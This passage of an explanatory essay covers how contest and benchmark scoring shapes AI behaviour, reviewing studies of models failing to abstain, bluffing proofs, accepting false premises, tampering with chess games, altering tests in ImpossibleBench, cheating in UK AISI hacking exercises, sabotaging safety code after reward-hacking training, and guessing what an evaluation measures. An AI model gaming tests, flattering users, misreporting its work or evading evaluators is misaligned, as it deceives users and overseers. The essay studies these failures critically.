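With no penalty, the expected score is simply p. Any guess that might be right therefore beats abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, so answering pays only when p is above 0.75. In general, a tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t should set the penalty at t ÷ (1 − t), which gives 1 for 50% and 9 for 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

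The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Imagine two models that each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

Most leaderboards would rank a model that guesses above an equally capable one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The AIME doesn't either, and training on verifiable rewards also encourages guessing. But the MAA's AMC 10 and AMC 12, the multiple-choice exams that lead to the AIME, give partial credit for a blank. A right answer earns 6 points and a blank earns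 1.5, so guessing raises the expected score only when a contestant is more than 25% confident.

The arithmetic shows which behavior earns points, but it takes an experiment to find out whether models learn it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer properly. For example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog, prescribed at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight.

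Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of the models that had received extra training in reasoning with the models they were built from. They found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often, on average, when they should have. The decline extended to mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning models usually do best. Giving one of the two reasoning versions more time to reason made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

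The researchers also followed a third model, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Its abstention worsened after the stage that used verifiable rewards, which is the most direct evidence that this kind of training can make a model less likely to abstain. However, the result covers only one family of models, and the AI judge that identified abstentions was right 88% of the time.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that such models can internally recognize an unsolvable problem without saying so. This suggests that their failure to abstain was partly a failure to report what they had noticed. Telling the models when to abstain made them abstain more often, so at least some of the failure was easy to correct.

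Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI's olympiad model left the IMO's sixth problem blank instead of bluffing. A bluff would also have scored zero, so the model's total would have been the same. The example is encouraging, but it covers only one problem and comes from the company that built the model.

Better evidence came in late 2026 from MathArena, a testing project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute in Sofia. It draws its questions from new mathematics papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong answers on the August set and presented all 13 as guesses, so a mathematician using the model would have known to check them. This would be less useful if the model also presented most of its correct answers as guesses.

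### Sound reasoning

By early 2025, leading models rivaled top students on the AIME, where only the final number counts. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning behind such answers using the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for students who did well on the AIME. They began testing within hours of the problems' release and eventually tested 11 models, each four times on all six problems. Experienced olympiad contestants graded the proofs, with two working independently on each problem.

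The best model, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. One of them was OpenAI's o3-mini, which was among the best reasoning models of the time but got 0.9 points. Its answers often described an essential step as "trivial" and left it out.

The models were also poor at recognizing their failures. Students usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. The main exceptions were two attempts in which o3 conceded that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. In all four of its attempts at the last problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited sources that the graders couldn't find.

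One mistake seems to have come directly from training on final answers. Developers usually train models to put the final answer in a box so a program can find it. On a problem that asked for all positive whole numbers with a certain property, Alibaba's QwQ correctly found that every even number had it. It then answered 2, apparently to have a single number to put in the box.

AI graders would have missed much of this. When Petrov and colleagues asked o3-mini to mark the proofs, it gave its own work an average of 19.5 points instead of 0.9, even though it had a marking scheme and a correct solution.

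The paper concluded that models had severe limitations in rigorous mathematics, but this soon became out of date. OpenAI's and Google's models reached gold-medal standard at the IMO four months later. MathArena then tested newer models on the 2026 USAMO, using AI graders whose marks its researchers reviewed by hand:

| Model | Final-answer contest problems | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
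| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

The best models had closed the gap between their final-answer and proof scores, but others hadn't. Claude Opus 4.6 had a nearly perfect score on that year's AIME and was only 4 points behind GPT-5.4 on final answers, yet it was 48 points behind on proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that proof contests are too small to rank models reliably. Still, a gap that large makes it unsafe to infer the quality of a model's proofs from its AIME score.

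### Resisting a false premise

Contest organizers check their problems carefully, so a student who is asked to prove a statement can assume it's true. People who use AI at work make mistakes, and they need a model that will point out their mistakes. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user who is wrong.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured it by altering 501 problems from that year's contests. One USAMO problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. The altered version asks for a proof that it has no such root. A language model proposed the changes, and an IMO medallist checked that the new statements were false but plausible. The researchers also gave the models the original problems:

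| Model | "Proved" the false statement | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 48.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 were almost equally good at the real problems, but DeepSeek's model accepted false statements nearly twice as often. An ordinary contest would have scored them about the same.

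Among the 11 models in *BrokenMath*, those that solved more problems tended to be less sycophantic. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. Some apparent sycophancy is therefore a lack of mathematical ability. But telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check each statement first cut its sycophancy rate by about 34 percentage points, so it could have caught many of the errors without becoming better at mathematics.

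MathArena now runs a harder test called BrokenArXiv, which uses statements that new research papers have shown to be false. When the test began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved these statements. On the August version, GPT-6 Astra made no such claim in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91.

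A model could get a similar result by never claiming to have proved anything. Dekoninck and colleagues checked for this with GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, by also asking it to prove the corresponding true statements. The model claimed a full proof in 70 of 106 attempts at true statements and in only 2 of 106 at false ones. The test didn't measure whether those 70 proofs were correct, but it did show that the model wasn't refusing everything.

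Other leading models are less reliable, and a model that is better at solving problems can be worse at resisting false claims. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.0% on MathArena's answer-only research questions, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 45.7%. On the false statements, Kimi scored 58.0% and Gemini 39.8%. Both would have done better by answering "I can't prove this" every time, which would have scored 66.7%.

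Flattery has also caused trouble outside mathematics. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it praised and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI later admitted it had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy. Its usual evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

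Contests probably weren't the main cause of that episode. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to the human ratings that companies use in training, because people have been shown to prefer responses that agree with them. Flattery can't raise the score from a program that checks AIME answers. Replacing human ratings with verifiable rewards may therefore remove one incentive for models to flatter people but strengthen the incentive to guess.

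### Keeping to the rules

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's author didn't intend. In a 2025 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reasoning models played chess from losing positions against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), models including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often tampered with the game instead of accepting defeat. Older models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o, tried this only after a hint that normal play wouldn't work.

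The chess study leaves some doubt about whether the models knew they were breaking a rule, because a model told to win might treat tampering as a clever solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed most of that doubt in *ImpossibleBench*. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. They told the models not to alter the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a mistake in them.

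GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of repository tasks but on only 2.9% of similar tasks made from programming-contest problems. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model had more tools and files on the repository tasks. On another set of altered contest problems, stricter instructions cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing. Programming contests normally hide their tests, so a contest score can't show what a model would do with access to them. Programmers at work usually have access, and they often ask an AI agent to keep trying until the tests pass. Allowing repeated submissions in *ImpossibleBench* raised the average success rate on the ordinary repository tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

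When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating, at least, seems to have come from having no other way to finish. Scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know" put models in a similar position.

Later work links the problem to training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in models from all the leading companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased it substantially, and so did letting models reason for longer. But outsiders can't see the companies' training tasks, so they can't tell whether models learned particular tricks that had earned rewards or a general habit of searching for any route to the goal.

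A 2025 study by Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, suggests that cheating in training can lead to worse behavior elsewhere. The researchers gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it on programming tasks where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it began to deceive people and cooperate with malicious requests, though the training hadn't rewarded either. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time.

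When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. This suggests that the wider misbehavior came partly from the model learning to do something it took to be forbidden. The researchers had deliberately taught it about cheating, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training.

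Newer models still break rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits. Every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates based on 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but even so, testers can't rely on a model to report its own violations.

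The rates also depend on who does the testing. Forkast reports that METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. In AISI's tests, the same model cheated slightly less than GPT-5.4, though the difference could be due to chance.

AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model and "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's models mostly cheated by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise, while Anthropic's models got around the restrictions on their test environment. A score that recorded only whether a model found the flag could reward an attack on the wrong system as much as an honest solution.

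### Can better scoring fix this?

Contests can reward honesty. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in their instructions and penalize wrong answers accordingly. They think separate hallucination tests won't be enough, because an honest model would still lose to one that guesses on the leaderboards that get the most attention. BrokenArXiv already gives 3 points for recognizing a false statement, 2 for admitting failure and none for a bogus proof.

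Penalizing wrong answers would work well for exams, but no single penalty can suit every use of a model, because a wrong answer about a drug dose matters far more than one in a quiz. Cheating is even harder to score, because someone has to detect it first. *ImpossibleBench* made detection easy by using tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. On an ordinary task, a result obtained by cheating may look the same as an honest one.

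AI companies may say that they test for these behaviors separately, though they seldom report the results on shared benchmarks. These tests can catch only what a company has thought to look for. For example, OpenAI's usual evaluations didn't stop it from releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Outsiders also mostly have to trust companies to run the tests and act on the results, although AISI and METR provide some independent checks.

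Separate tests are useful only if they measure something that ordinary benchmarks don't. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without having worked specifically on safety.

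The same problem affects the tests that use false statements, because a model that is better at mathematics can spot a false theorem more easily. GPT-6 Astra's 77 correct rejections on BrokenArXiv could therefore reflect its mathematical ability. The 91 responses stating that it couldn't find a proof are better evidence of honesty, since the model hadn't worked out that the statement was false and still didn't offer a bogus proof. In *BrokenMath*, models of similar ability differed widely, which also suggests that these tests measure more than mathematical skill.

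Developers could also start competing on honesty scores, and Dekoninck and colleagues showed how easily they could train for one. They ran their question-writing system on older papers, produced almost 6,000 questions with checkable answers, and used them to train a small model. Its score on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv rose by 10.6 percentage points. That may be a real improvement, since learning to doubt false theorems is useful. But a model trained only on such questions could still be careless about everything other than theorems.

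A model may also try to work out what a test is for. Forkast describes an evaluation by the safety organization Apollo Research in which GPT-5.6 Sol did this. In about 70% of the samples where it tried, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so trying didn't help it much. A model that guessed correctly might behave well only on tests it recognized. MathArena replaces its false statements every month so models can't memorize them, but the request to prove something false would still be familiar to a model trained on earlier editions.
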